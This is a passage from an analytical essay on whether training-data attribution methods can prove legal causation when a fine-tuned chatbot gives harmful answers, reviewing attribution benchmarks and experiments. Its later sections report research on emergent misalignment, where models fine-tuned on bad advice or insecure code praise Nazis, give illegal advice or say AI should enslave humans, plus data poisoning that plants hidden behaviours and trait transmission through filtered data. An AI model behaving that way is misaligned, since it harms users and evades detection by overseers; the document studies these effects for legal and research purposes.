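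Researchers who develop attribution methods have given similar warnings. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how training examples influence generated outputs, cautions that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

Shapley values also do not depend on fault. In the three-source example, the forum posts receive 17 points and the purchased pairs 23, whether or not the people who wrote the posts owed the patient a duty. If they owed none, a court would not order them to pay, and would have to decide whether the dataset provider should bear their share or the patient should go without it.

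## How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers test an attribution estimate by retraining the model without the data in question and comparing the retrained model's behaviour with the prediction. An expert witness is most likely to rely on an estimate when retraining costs too much, so a court has to judge the method by its record on models that researchers could afford to retrain.

### The linear datamodeling score

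The standard measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and train at least one model on each. They measure some behaviour of each model, such as its error on a test question. They also predict that behaviour, usually by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured values. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Researchers usually average it over many test questions.

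Suppose an expert removes five random parts of the health chatbot's fine-tuning data, one at a time:

| Part removed | Predicted fall in dangerous answers per 100 | Actual fall (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 6 |
| C | 0.2 | 8 |
| D | 0.5 | 20 |
| E | 0.4 | 11 |

Only B and C are in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.9, even though the actual effects are 20 to 40 times as large as the predicted ones. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a rank correlation does not test whether predicted changes are the right size. The but-for test depends on size, because an effect of half an answer in 100 would hardly ever decide a case, while an effect of 20 answers might.

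It can be hard to tell how good a particular LDS is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, checked 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of training runs, and found that predictions and results together came close to a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. For such a distribution, a standard formula converts an LDS of s into the chance that the method correctly picks which of two random subsets gives the higher result:

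Chance = 1/2 + arcsin(2 sin(πs/6)) / π

| LDS | Approximate chance of picking correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 57% |
| 0.4 | 64% |
| 0.86 | 84% |
| 0.96 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 96% |

Even a high LDS is weak evidence about one example or one supplier, because it is measured on random removals, which are unlike removing all 400 faulty pairs. Removing a random 1 per cent of the 50,000 purchased pairs takes out only about 4 of the faulty ones, and removing a random half takes out about 200.

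The difference matters most when data is redundant. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a study of image generators, gives the example of a feature that appears in over half of the training pictures. Removing some of those pictures may have little effect until enough are gone, and then the effect can rise sharply.

### MAGIC's results

MAGIC, the method that differentiates through the whole training run, has come close to a perfect LDS. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it in 2025 on an image classifier and two language models. Chen and colleagues, a group that also included Ilyas, tested it again in 2026, with 300 retrained models for each size of removal:

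| Model | Data removed | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 image classifier (2025) | 1% | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions (2025) | 1% | 0.97 |
| ResNet-9 image classifier (2026) | 1% | 0.91 |
| ResNet-9 image classifier (2026) | 5% | 0.78 |
| 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on short stories (2026) | 1% | 0.995 |
| The same language model (2026) | 5% | 0.996 |

In the 2025 tests with 1 per cent removed, older methods reached only 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC also predicted the size of each change accurately. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far from the right order of magnitude that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph.

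These tests suited MAGIC in one respect, because the retraining held randomness fixed, as MAGIC does. The older methods estimate an average over many possible runs, so they would not match a single run perfectly even if their averages were right. The single run is arguably the better target for a claim about the particular chatbot a patient used.

The language-model tests also covered only fine-tuning of a model that someone else had pretrained. The 2026 test used just 2,048 passages for fine-tuning, so removing 1 per cent meant removing about 20. Both studies predicted the model's loss, which can change without changing the answer a user sees.

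### Learning arithmetic from scratch

In November 2026, *MathaMAGICal* reported tests of MAGIC on models with 86 million and 152 million parameters that researchers had trained from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, separate facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and computer code. The researchers trained the models on problems that required multiplying and then adding, and tested them on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying.

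Attribution over the full training run failed. As MAGIC worked backwards through the 86-million-parameter model's 30,518 training steps, the sensitivity it carried grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Over the whole run, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵², which is far too large for the usual computer number format. About 45 per cent of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Capping the growth made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. Each figure came from 12 retrained models, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

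Short stretches of training gave much better results. The researchers took saved copies of the 152-million-parameter model from four points in its training, trained each for another 100 steps on new data, and attributed only those steps. They removed 1 per cent of the new data at a time and retrained 48 times for each copy:

| Problems solved at the start of the 100 steps | Median LDS |
|---|---|
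| 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

The lowest score came just as the model began to solve the test problems, when someone tracing a behaviour's origin would most want a reliable answer. A simpler method, comparing gradients at a single saved copy of the model, scored 0.21 and 0.13 in the two windows where the researchers tried it, both at 152 million parameters.

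A hundred steps is about 0.1 per cent of the larger model's full training, but it could be enough for a small fine-tuning job. One pass through the 50,000 purchased pairs would take 98 steps with 512 examples per step, or about 780 steps with 64. In the 86-million-parameter model, the LDS fell to 0.28 over 200 steps and to −0.08 over 400, and a test with 64 examples per step scored 0.08. The number of steps and the number of examples per step changed together in these tests, so the researchers could not tell which mattered more. An expert in the chatbot case would therefore need to validate the method on the software firm's own training settings.

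### DATE-LM and simpler methods

Because LDS tests take a lot of computation, some researchers test attribution on practical tasks instead. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler techniques at selecting training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. The simpler techniques included BM25, a standard search based on shared words, and representation similarity, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts. No method did best on every task.

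For one test of tracing facts, the researchers taught models falsehoods by changing the answer in half of the examples about a chosen subject, for instance from Italy to Canada. They collected questions that a model then answered falsely every time. For each changed subject, they removed the ten examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and asked the questions again:

| Method that chose the examples | False answers, Pythia (1 billion parameters) | False answers, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
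|---|---|---|
| BM25 word search | 17.9% | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 13.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient similarity, counting gradient length | 17.0% | 32.5% |
| Gradient similarity, ignoring gradient length | 12.7% | 1.0% |
| LESS, which compares compressed gradients | 12.4% | 23.0% |

On the larger model, one attribution method found examples whose removal almost eliminated the falsehoods, while a similar method did worse than a word search. The results include no control in which the researchers removed ten random examples. The researchers had selected questions that the original model always got wrong, so some of the drop in falsehoods could have come from retraining alone.

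The method that was best at finding supporting documents was not the best at finding the examples that caused the model's answers. On an older fact-tracing test with the larger Llama model, BM25 placed 87 per cent of the supporting examples in its first 50 results, while LESS placed 4 per cent. Yet removing the top ten examples chosen by LESS reduced the model's accuracy more. When Jiao and colleagues retrained the model without them, it gave the right answer 29 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent when they removed BM25's top ten.

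The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations to test how well different methods could find them. They then added safe examples that looked similar to the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. On the larger Llama model, the accuracy of LESS fell from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. The accuracy of Wildguard, a model that others had built to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. An attribution method might similarly confuse the faulty ibuprofen pairs with correct warnings about ibuprofen in the same dataset.

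Attribution also worked much better when it started from labelled examples of unsafe behaviour than from the model's own unsafe answers. With the model's own answers, the accuracy of LESS with Pythia fell from 0.72 to 0.006 on one of the three datasets, about the same as a random ranking, and it fell steeply on the other two. A claimant would naturally start from the answer the chatbot actually gave, which produced the worse results in this experiment.

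Finally, Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe and retrained. On one test of the larger Llama model, removing those chosen by LESS cut the rate of seriously unsafe answers from 41 to 23 per cent. But a model trained with none of the 97 unsafe examples had a rate of 32 per cent, and it would be odd if removing 30 examples made a model safer than leaving out all 97. The difference may well be due to chance, because the rates were averaged over five rounds of answers, and this does not remove differences between training runs.

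### Random seeds and error bars

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change its behaviour as much as changing some of its data. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes three training runs with identical settings but different seeds. A behaviour under study appeared in all three, with strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7.

Chance also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. Vary and colleagues give a formula for the effect on an ordinary correlation:

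Measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of models trained on each subset. λ compares two kinds of variation in the results: the variation between runs on the same data, divided by the variation caused by changing the data. With their estimates of λ, even a perfect method could score no more than this:

| Experiment | λ | Best possible score, one model per subset | Best possible score, five models per subset |
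|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 image classifier | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT trained on questions and answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Vary and colleagues correct for this by training at least two models on each subset, measuring how much the models differ, and subtracting that variation. The correction gives a fairer estimate of a method's overall accuracy, but it does not make the effect of a single example easier to see.

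In the arithmetic experiments, the effects of individual passages depended almost entirely on the training run. When the researchers changed the seed, the number of examples per step or the optimisation method, the new ranking of passages had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. The effects of whole categories of data were much more stable. The researchers deleted each arithmetic format in turn and trained with three seeds. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems with any seed, compared with between 143 and 155 when they instead deleted the same amount of random data. A claimant therefore has a better chance of proving the effect of a supplier's whole dataset, or of a large group of similar errors, than the effect of one document.

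Repeated retraining also gives an error bar. The expert trains several models with the disputed data and several without it, then compares the difference between the two averages with the variation inside each group. In the earlier example, the health chatbot gave 60 dangerous answers in 100 when trained on the dataset as sold, and 55 without the errors that a reasonable check would have caught. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 5. With five models in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 12, so the removed errors might have had no effect. With 20 models in each group, it would run from about 2 to 8. Asking one model thousands of questions would not replace the extra training runs, because it measures the result of only one run.

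### The dispute over fragility

Koh and Liang raised hopes in 2017 that influence functions could predict the results of retraining neural networks. In 2021, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, by Basu, Pope and Feizi, reported that the estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deeper ones. Their accuracy also depended on how the network was built and trained.

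Two later findings partly explain the failure. The formula estimates a quantity that is not exactly the leave-one-out effect, and random variation easily obscures the effect of a single example. With their proof, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also answered the objection that the formula assumes a single best solution.

MAGIC showed that an influence function can be very accurate in a deep network when it is calculated exactly. The older approximations are still weak on the same tests, so MAGIC's scores are the wrong evidence for an expert to cite in support of an EK-FAC estimate. Exact calculation is also still sensitive to how the network is trained. In the arithmetic experiments, MAGIC needed a small damping constant in the training procedure. The scores were infinite or undefined when the constant was zero, the LDS was 0.96 when it was one millionth, and the model no longer learned arithmetic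 when it was one ten-thousandth or more.

### Estimates by outsiders

A patient who sues usually has neither the model nor its training data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, examined what an outsider could do with the data alone. The outsider trains a substitute model on the same data and calculates attribution scores from that. The researchers used TRAK and tested the scores against 50 retrained copies of the real model:

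| Real model | Substitute | Size relative to the real model | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | Smaller version of the same design | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 | Very small related network | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18, which has a different layout | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 | Same design | 1 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2, a reduced version | 0.66 | 0.16 |
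| GPT-2 | Very small version | 0.03 | 0.10 |

A substitute model with a similar design worked almost as well as an identical one, even at a quarter of the size. A substitute with a different design did much worse. Training the substitute to imitate the real model's outputs made little difference, so querying a chatbot does not make up for not knowing how its developer built it.

Even with an identical design, though, the scores were low. GPT-2's score of 0.17 means the estimates would pick the better of two random subsets about 56 per cent of the time. The researchers also calculated estimates from a copy of GPT-2 that had never trained on the data, and its LDS was slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's (0.18 against 0.16). They see this as useful for selecting data with less computation. In a lawsuit it would be a reason for doubt, because a method that works equally well with a model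 that never saw the data may be detecting general features of the text rather than what the defendant's model learned from it.

All of these experiments assume that the outsider has the complete training dataset. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary is not enough to train a substitute model. A dataset provider being sued is somewhat better placed than the patient, because it has its own data and can fine-tune a public model of the same type to see how the faulty pairs affect it, although it may not know what else the software firm used.

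### Scores and interested parties

Anyone with money at stake has a reason to influence attribution scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied a scheme that pays data providers according to their scores. In tests on image classification and text generation, a dishonest provider could raise its payment to about two to six times the honest amount. The experiments did not test whether someone could lower a score, as a defendant would want to do, but they still give a court reason to ask who prepared the data and whether the parties knew in advance which method an expert would use.

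An expert can also affect the result without changing the data, by choosing the method's settings. Testing each setting by retraining would guard against this, but *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) notes that such tests typically take hundreds or thousands of retrained models, too many to be practical for choosing settings.

### From small models to commercial ones

The best LDS results for language models come from fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model and from short stretches of training in much smaller ones. Jiao and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter model, but only to test removing a few highly ranked examples, and they consider it infeasible to scale LDS tests up much further. Image generators are also hard to test this way. According to *Concept-TRAK*, an LDS test often needs 64 or more retrained models, and training one text-to-image model to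 a barely usable standard takes about eight days on one processor.

Retraining a commercial model would cost far more. BLOOM, an older model, has 176 billion parameters. Retraining it 50 times, with 1 per cent of its data removed each time, would cost roughly 100 to 250 million dollars and take almost 15 years on the original 384 processors.

*LoRIF* (2026) proposes the tail-patch score as a check for the largest models. It needs no retraining and uses only the examples a method ranks highest. In the paper's experiments, most methods that did well on LDS also did well on this check. But the models were small enough to retrain 100 times, so the results don't establish that the two measures still agree for models too large to retrain.

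Larger models can also respond differently to the same data. Training on Jiao and colleagues' mixture of true and altered facts raised the share of correct answers from 51 to 57 per cent in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It lowered the share from 86 to 37 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model, which had probably learned many of the facts already. An expert who had tested only the smaller model would have concluded that the dataset made answers more accurate.

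## Experiments with harmful fine-tuning data

An expert investigating a fine-tuner can often experiment on the actual model instead of a smaller substitute. The model the fine-tuner started from usually still exists, so the expert can put the same questions to it and to the fine-tuned version. Many companies fine-tune by training only a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and removing the adapter restores the original model. Fine-tuning datasets are also small. One pass through 5,900 examples takes 369 training steps at 16 examples per step, so researchers can repeat the training dozens of times on different parts of the data.

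In the health chatbot case, the software firm's causal role is therefore the easiest to test. The dataset provider's is almost as easy if the firm kept the data. In many of the relevant experiments, training a model on one kind of bad data unexpectedly made it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also responded to harmless questions by praising Nazi ideology, giving illegal advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans, none of which appeared in the dataset. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers 20 per cent of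 the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning does not show that the flaws in the code caused the misalignment, since any further training might have weakened the model's safeguards. Betley and colleagues therefore trained other copies on secure code, and on the same insecure code with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Neither dataset produced similar misalignment. The second result could help a dataset provider that, for example, sold wrong answers clearly labelled as mistakes. If a fine-tuner deleted the labels before training, the answers might become harmful only because of the deletion.

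Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a comparison that comes close to the but-for test for a bad dataset. They fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of sound advice, and separate copies on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice in the same field. The results for medical advice were:

| Model | Misaligned answers after sound advice | Misaligned answers after harmful advice |
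|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 0% | 35.0% |

Legal and security advice gave similar results, with rates of 17 to 27 per cent after harmful advice and at most 0.4 per cent after sound advice. Vetter and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so they did not measure the variation between training runs. But the gap was at least 16 percentage points in all twelve comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If a careful provider would have sold sound advice instead, the harmful dataset as a whole was a but-for cause of the models' tendency to misbehave.

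A dataset with only a few errors may not cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, made datasets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of good and bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75 per cent of the examples were insecure. The 400 faulty pairs are only 0.8 per cent of the health chatbot's dataset, so they would probably not make the chatbot generally malicious, but they could still teach it the falsehood about ibuprofen.

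### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

If several suppliers contributed to a thoroughly bad dataset, each can say that its own part made no difference. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested how much the parts matter. They used three of Wang and colleagues' datasets, which contain bad advice about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples from each dataset and kept 100 for testing.

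They then asked each model 44 questions and collected ten answers to each. One question came from a babysitter who had given a child adult ibuprofen, and others asked about the model's political beliefs or what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 9 for how well it matched human values, and the researchers counted scores below 3 as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95 per cent of OLMo's answers were aligned. After training on the bad career advice, about 45 per cent were misaligned.

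To estimate each example's influence, Paulo and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model's better and worse answers to the same question. This directed the scores towards misalignment and away from features that all the answers shared, such as being in English. They calculated the scores with EK-FAC and with a simpler comparison of gradients, which gave similar results. They then removed part of the data and trained again, using four random initialisations and three orders of the examples, or 12 runs for each experiment:

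| Career advice used for fine-tuning | Misaligned answers (approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | Under 5% |
| All 5,900 examples | 45% |
| All but a random 20% | 45% |
| All but the most influential 20% | 40% |
| All but the least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| A random 5% | Slightly over 45% |

Training on a random 5 per cent alone (295 examples) was enough to restore the full effect. The experiment therefore shows overdetermination in a real model. Suppose 20 suppliers had each provided a random 295 examples. Removing any one supplier's data would hardly have changed the rate of misaligned answers, so no supplier would be a but-for cause of it. But each supplier's data alone would have produced about the same rate, much like the merging fires. The comparison is imperfect because each supplier's data would have made only about 45 per cent of answers misaligned, whereas either fire alone would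 have burned the house down.

Training on 1 per cent of the data, or 59 examples, was not enough. If 100 suppliers had each provided that much, the case would be more like the three people pushing the car off the cliff. However, one pass through 59 examples takes only four training steps. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the original number of steps, the most influential 1 per cent produced most of the full effect, while the least influential 1 per cent barely raised the rate. Whether a supplier's data is sufficient alone may therefore depend on how many times the fine-tuner chooses to repeat it.

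The examples with low scores were still harmful. The rate ranged from 20 to 60 per cent, depending on which 5 per cent of the data the researchers chose. One of the most influential answers told a digital marketer to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. Both are bad advice, but removing the milder kind leaves a higher proportion of absurd answers in the dataset, which may be why the rate rose.

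Paulo and colleagues could not convincingly explain what makes an example influential. Overconfidence and obvious wrongness correlated only moderately with the scores. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked at individual tokens instead of whole examples. They identified the tokens whose probability fine-tuning had raised most, then repeated the training while preventing the model from learning to produce them. Misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while doing the same with an equal number of random tokens changed nothing. In Llama, the important tokens seemed to relate more to confident phrasing than to the subject of the advice. If nearly every example has the same confident style, that could explain why removing a fifth of them has little effect.

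An example's effect on the model is also distinct from whether its content is bad. Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and compared EK-FAC with the content filter WildGuard. WildGuard separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made more mistakes. Yet removing the examples EK-FAC chose reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those WildGuard chose. An expert might use a content filter to help show which data was faulty, but would need attribution or retraining to show which data affected the model's behaviour.

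### The probability of causation for part of a dataset

By the excess-risk formula, the probability of causation for the most influential fifth of the career advice is (45 − 40)/45, or 11 per cent, if that fifth never prevents a misaligned answer. Without that condition, the formula gives only the lower limit:

| Disputed data | Misaligned answers without it | If it never protects | Without that condition |
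|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 45% | 0% | 0–100% |
| The most influential fifth | 40% | 11% | 11–100% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% | Condition not met | 0–100% |
| The whole dataset | Under 5% | Over 89% | Over 89% |

Some of the data appears to protect against misalignment, since removing the least influential fifth made the model worse. That does not prove that the most influential fifth is also protective, but it makes it hard to assume otherwise. A single training example could make dangerous answers about medicines more likely and extreme political answers less likely. The figures therefore leave open the possibility that the most influential fifth was a but-for cause of every misaligned answer, but they do not show that it probably caused any of them.

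The probability of causation for the whole dataset is well above 50 per cent under either assumption. It would be close to 100 per cent if the rate after sound advice were almost zero, as it was in Vetter and colleagues' experiments. A claimant who can sue whoever chose or supplied the whole dataset is therefore in a far stronger position than one who can sue only the supplier of a fifth of it.

These rates are averages over 44 questions, so they are weak evidence about any one conversation. Misalignment varied widely between the questions and was generally most common when users asked about dangerous situations. Suppose a patient's question drew a dangerous answer 80 per cent of the time with all the data and 30 per cent without the influential fifth. The formula would give 62.5 per cent for that conversation, compared with 11 per cent using the average rates. An expert who tests the recorded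 conversation itself should ask a doctor to judge the answers instead of relying on a language model's score for human values.

### Disagreement between methods and models

*Concept Influence* proposes tracing a general trait, instead of one answer, to training data. The method takes a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the trait, such as "evil", and estimates how much each training example strengthens it. The method was tested on four datasets, covering opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half of each dataset was sound and half was bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the evil score that a language model gave the retrained model's answers. On average, the new method reduced this score more than ordinary influence functions did.

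One of its examples shows a risk of starting from the exact words of a harmful answer. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and added some remarks about identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions pointed to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. The concept method pointed to groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. But an expert using the concept method has to choose the concept, and a general measure of evil would be a poor choice for a claim about ibuprofen and warfarin.

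Training on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20 per cent of the data could make a model substantially worse than training on all of it. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the selected part. The secure code in the full dataset had apparently kept the score down. A provider's bad data could therefore be almost harmless or dangerous, depending on what other data a fine-tuner mixes with it.

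The two methods did not agree closely on which examples mattered. The correlation between their scores was only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, and lower on the fourth, medical advice. Opposing experts could therefore each use a respectable method and blame different examples. Retraining the model without the examples on each expert's list would be a better way to settle the dispute than arguing about the theory behind the scores.

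The influential examples also differ between models. Paulo and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, all of which became misaligned after training on the bad advice. For the automotive dataset, the correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education it was sometimes negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only a small part of the disagreement. Scores from another model could still help choose which data to remove, but a model's own scores generally worked better.

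In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference. They compared the gradients of 6,000 secure and 6,000 insecure coding examples with those of each misaligned model's harmful answers. In a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5 per cent of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4 per cent, where chance would give 50. A provider who sold the same data to two companies might face strong attribution evidence in one case and weak evidence in the other, even if the data had made both models misaligned.

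### Separating the stages of training

If the fine-tuner was the last to train the model, an expert can measure the effect of fine-tuning directly by comparing the model before and after. This is harder if another company trained the model further. Suppose the clinic had fine-tuned the health chatbot again on its own advice sheets. The expert would then need to know how the final chatbot would have behaved with the clinic's fine-tuning but without the software firm's.

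The method that Zhang and colleagues developed estimates this from the recorded change in the parameters at each step of the disputed stage. It calculates how every later step would have passed that change on, enlarged it or reduced it. The researchers checked the estimates by skipping a stage and repeating the later ones:

| Task, trained in three stages | Correlation for stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
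|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The paper proves an upper limit on the estimate's error, but that limit can grow exponentially with the number of training steps after the stage begins. In theory, so, the method is more reliable for a late fine-tuner than for the company that did the pretraining. The results for faces fit that expectation, but the X-ray results do not. The method also requires detailed records of the training run, and the researchers have not shown that it works on very large models. The software firm may find it simpler to save its model before handing it over, so that an expert can later repeat the clinic's short training from either starting point.

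Later training can also undo the effects of earlier training. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model made misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each. Misalignment on their main test fell to 0.1 per cent. Training on sound health advice instead reduced it to 0.5 per cent, although some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. If the clinic's training had repaired the chatbot in this way, the software firm's bad data would no longer be a cause of later answers. A claimant might also argue that the firm should have tested and repaired the chatbot itself. The comparison would then be between the released chatbot and a repaired one, both trained on the bad data.

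### The pretraining defence

A fine-tuner whose data contained only bad career advice may argue that the malicious behaviour came from the original model. Wang and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment gives this defence some support. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. One feature, which they called "toxic persona", was most active on passages in which morally questionable characters spoke. It became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

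The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the malicious characters because they are likely to give such advice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a more general version of this idea, in which later training selects one of the personas learned in pretraining to be the model's assistant and refines it.

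Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. In Gemma 3, strengthening a single existing feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and many of these were about villains, domination and abuse. Fine-tuning on a selection of these texts produced at most 4.6 per cent misaligned answers, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same texts raised the rate to as much as 10.8 per cent, with few incoherent answers.

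The search is limited evidence about pretraining because the documents came from a public collection that may differ from the models' actual training data, and a document that activates a feature did not necessarily help create it. The original texts may also have failed to cause misalignment because of their format, since web pages are strange responses to a chatbot user's questions.

Even if the persona explanation is right, it does not rule out the fine-tuner as a cause. On that explanation, the bad advice strengthened a malicious persona that already existed but had almost no effect until then. The harmful behaviour required both the persona and the bad advice, so both pass the but-for test, just as warfarin and ibuprofen can both be causes of the same bleeding. As with smoking and asbestos, both could have a high probability of causation, in this case close to 100 per cent each.

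The defence matters more to how the companies divide the loss. The fine-tuner could obtain a contribution from the developer of the general model only if the developer was also liable to the injured person. Training a model on novels and web pages that include villains is not obviously careless. If the developer did nothing wrong, the fine-tuner may have to bear the whole loss, even though pretraining was a necessary part of the cause.

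A developer could also argue that choosing its pretraining data more carefully would not have helped. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one with extra material intended to encourage good behaviour and another with filtered data. These two were less misaligned than the others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), however, found that pretraining could contribute. In a small artificial setting, a larger share of misaligned pretraining data made the effects of narrow bad fine-tuning spread further on a hard task, from about 0.20 to 0.37 relative to the effect on the task itself. The evidence that the fine-tuning data was a cause is still stronger, since replacing it with sound advice almost eliminated misalignment.

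### What a supplier could foresee

A claimant in negligence must also show that the kind of harm was foreseeable. Someone who sells false medical advice for training chatbots can foresee that a chatbot will repeat it. It is much harder to foresee that training a chatbot on bad car maintenance advice will lead it to suggest robbing a bank, as happened in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments. Betley and colleagues write that their first findings surprised even researchers in the field. A company that fine-tuned a model before they published those findings in February 2025 can fairly rely on that surprise, but the argument is weaker for companies that did so later.

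Even a tiny share of a very large dataset can change a model's behaviour when an attacker plants it deliberately. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of documents needed to create a hidden harmful behaviour stayed almost the same as the models and datasets grew. Planted documents could therefore be a but-for cause of that behaviour while making up a minute share of the data. The attacker intends this effect, but for the provider the issue is whether reasonable checks would have found the documents.

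Checking the data is less useful when it looks harmless. Reddy and colleagues examined Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They removed the fifth whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers, and trained a small Qwen model on the rest. A standard attack on the model's safeguards then succeeded 37 per cent of the time, compared with 47.7 per cent after training on the full dataset. When a language model read the examples and chose which fifth to remove, the rate was 47.3 per cent. The examples removed by gradient included failed attempts to run computer code and arithmetic problems told as stories. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns only suggestive, and it would be hard to show that a provider was careless for including arithmetic problems.

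Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, give an even more difficult example. They made a GPT-4.1 model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. After removing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, they trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 10 per cent of the new model's answers were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the controls. Training on the misaligned model's solutions to school mathematics problems also produced misalignment, even after the researchers removed wrong answers and any visible signs of misalignment.

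In the researchers' tests with animal preferences, a trait passed reliably from one model to another only when both had started from the same or closely matched parameters. A provider could therefore read every line of a generated dataset without learning whether it was dangerous to a particular customer. Because the provider knows which model generated the data and the customer knows which model it will train, a court might reasonably expect the provider to record and disclose where the data came from, and the customer to ask.

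## Removing single sources from large data pools

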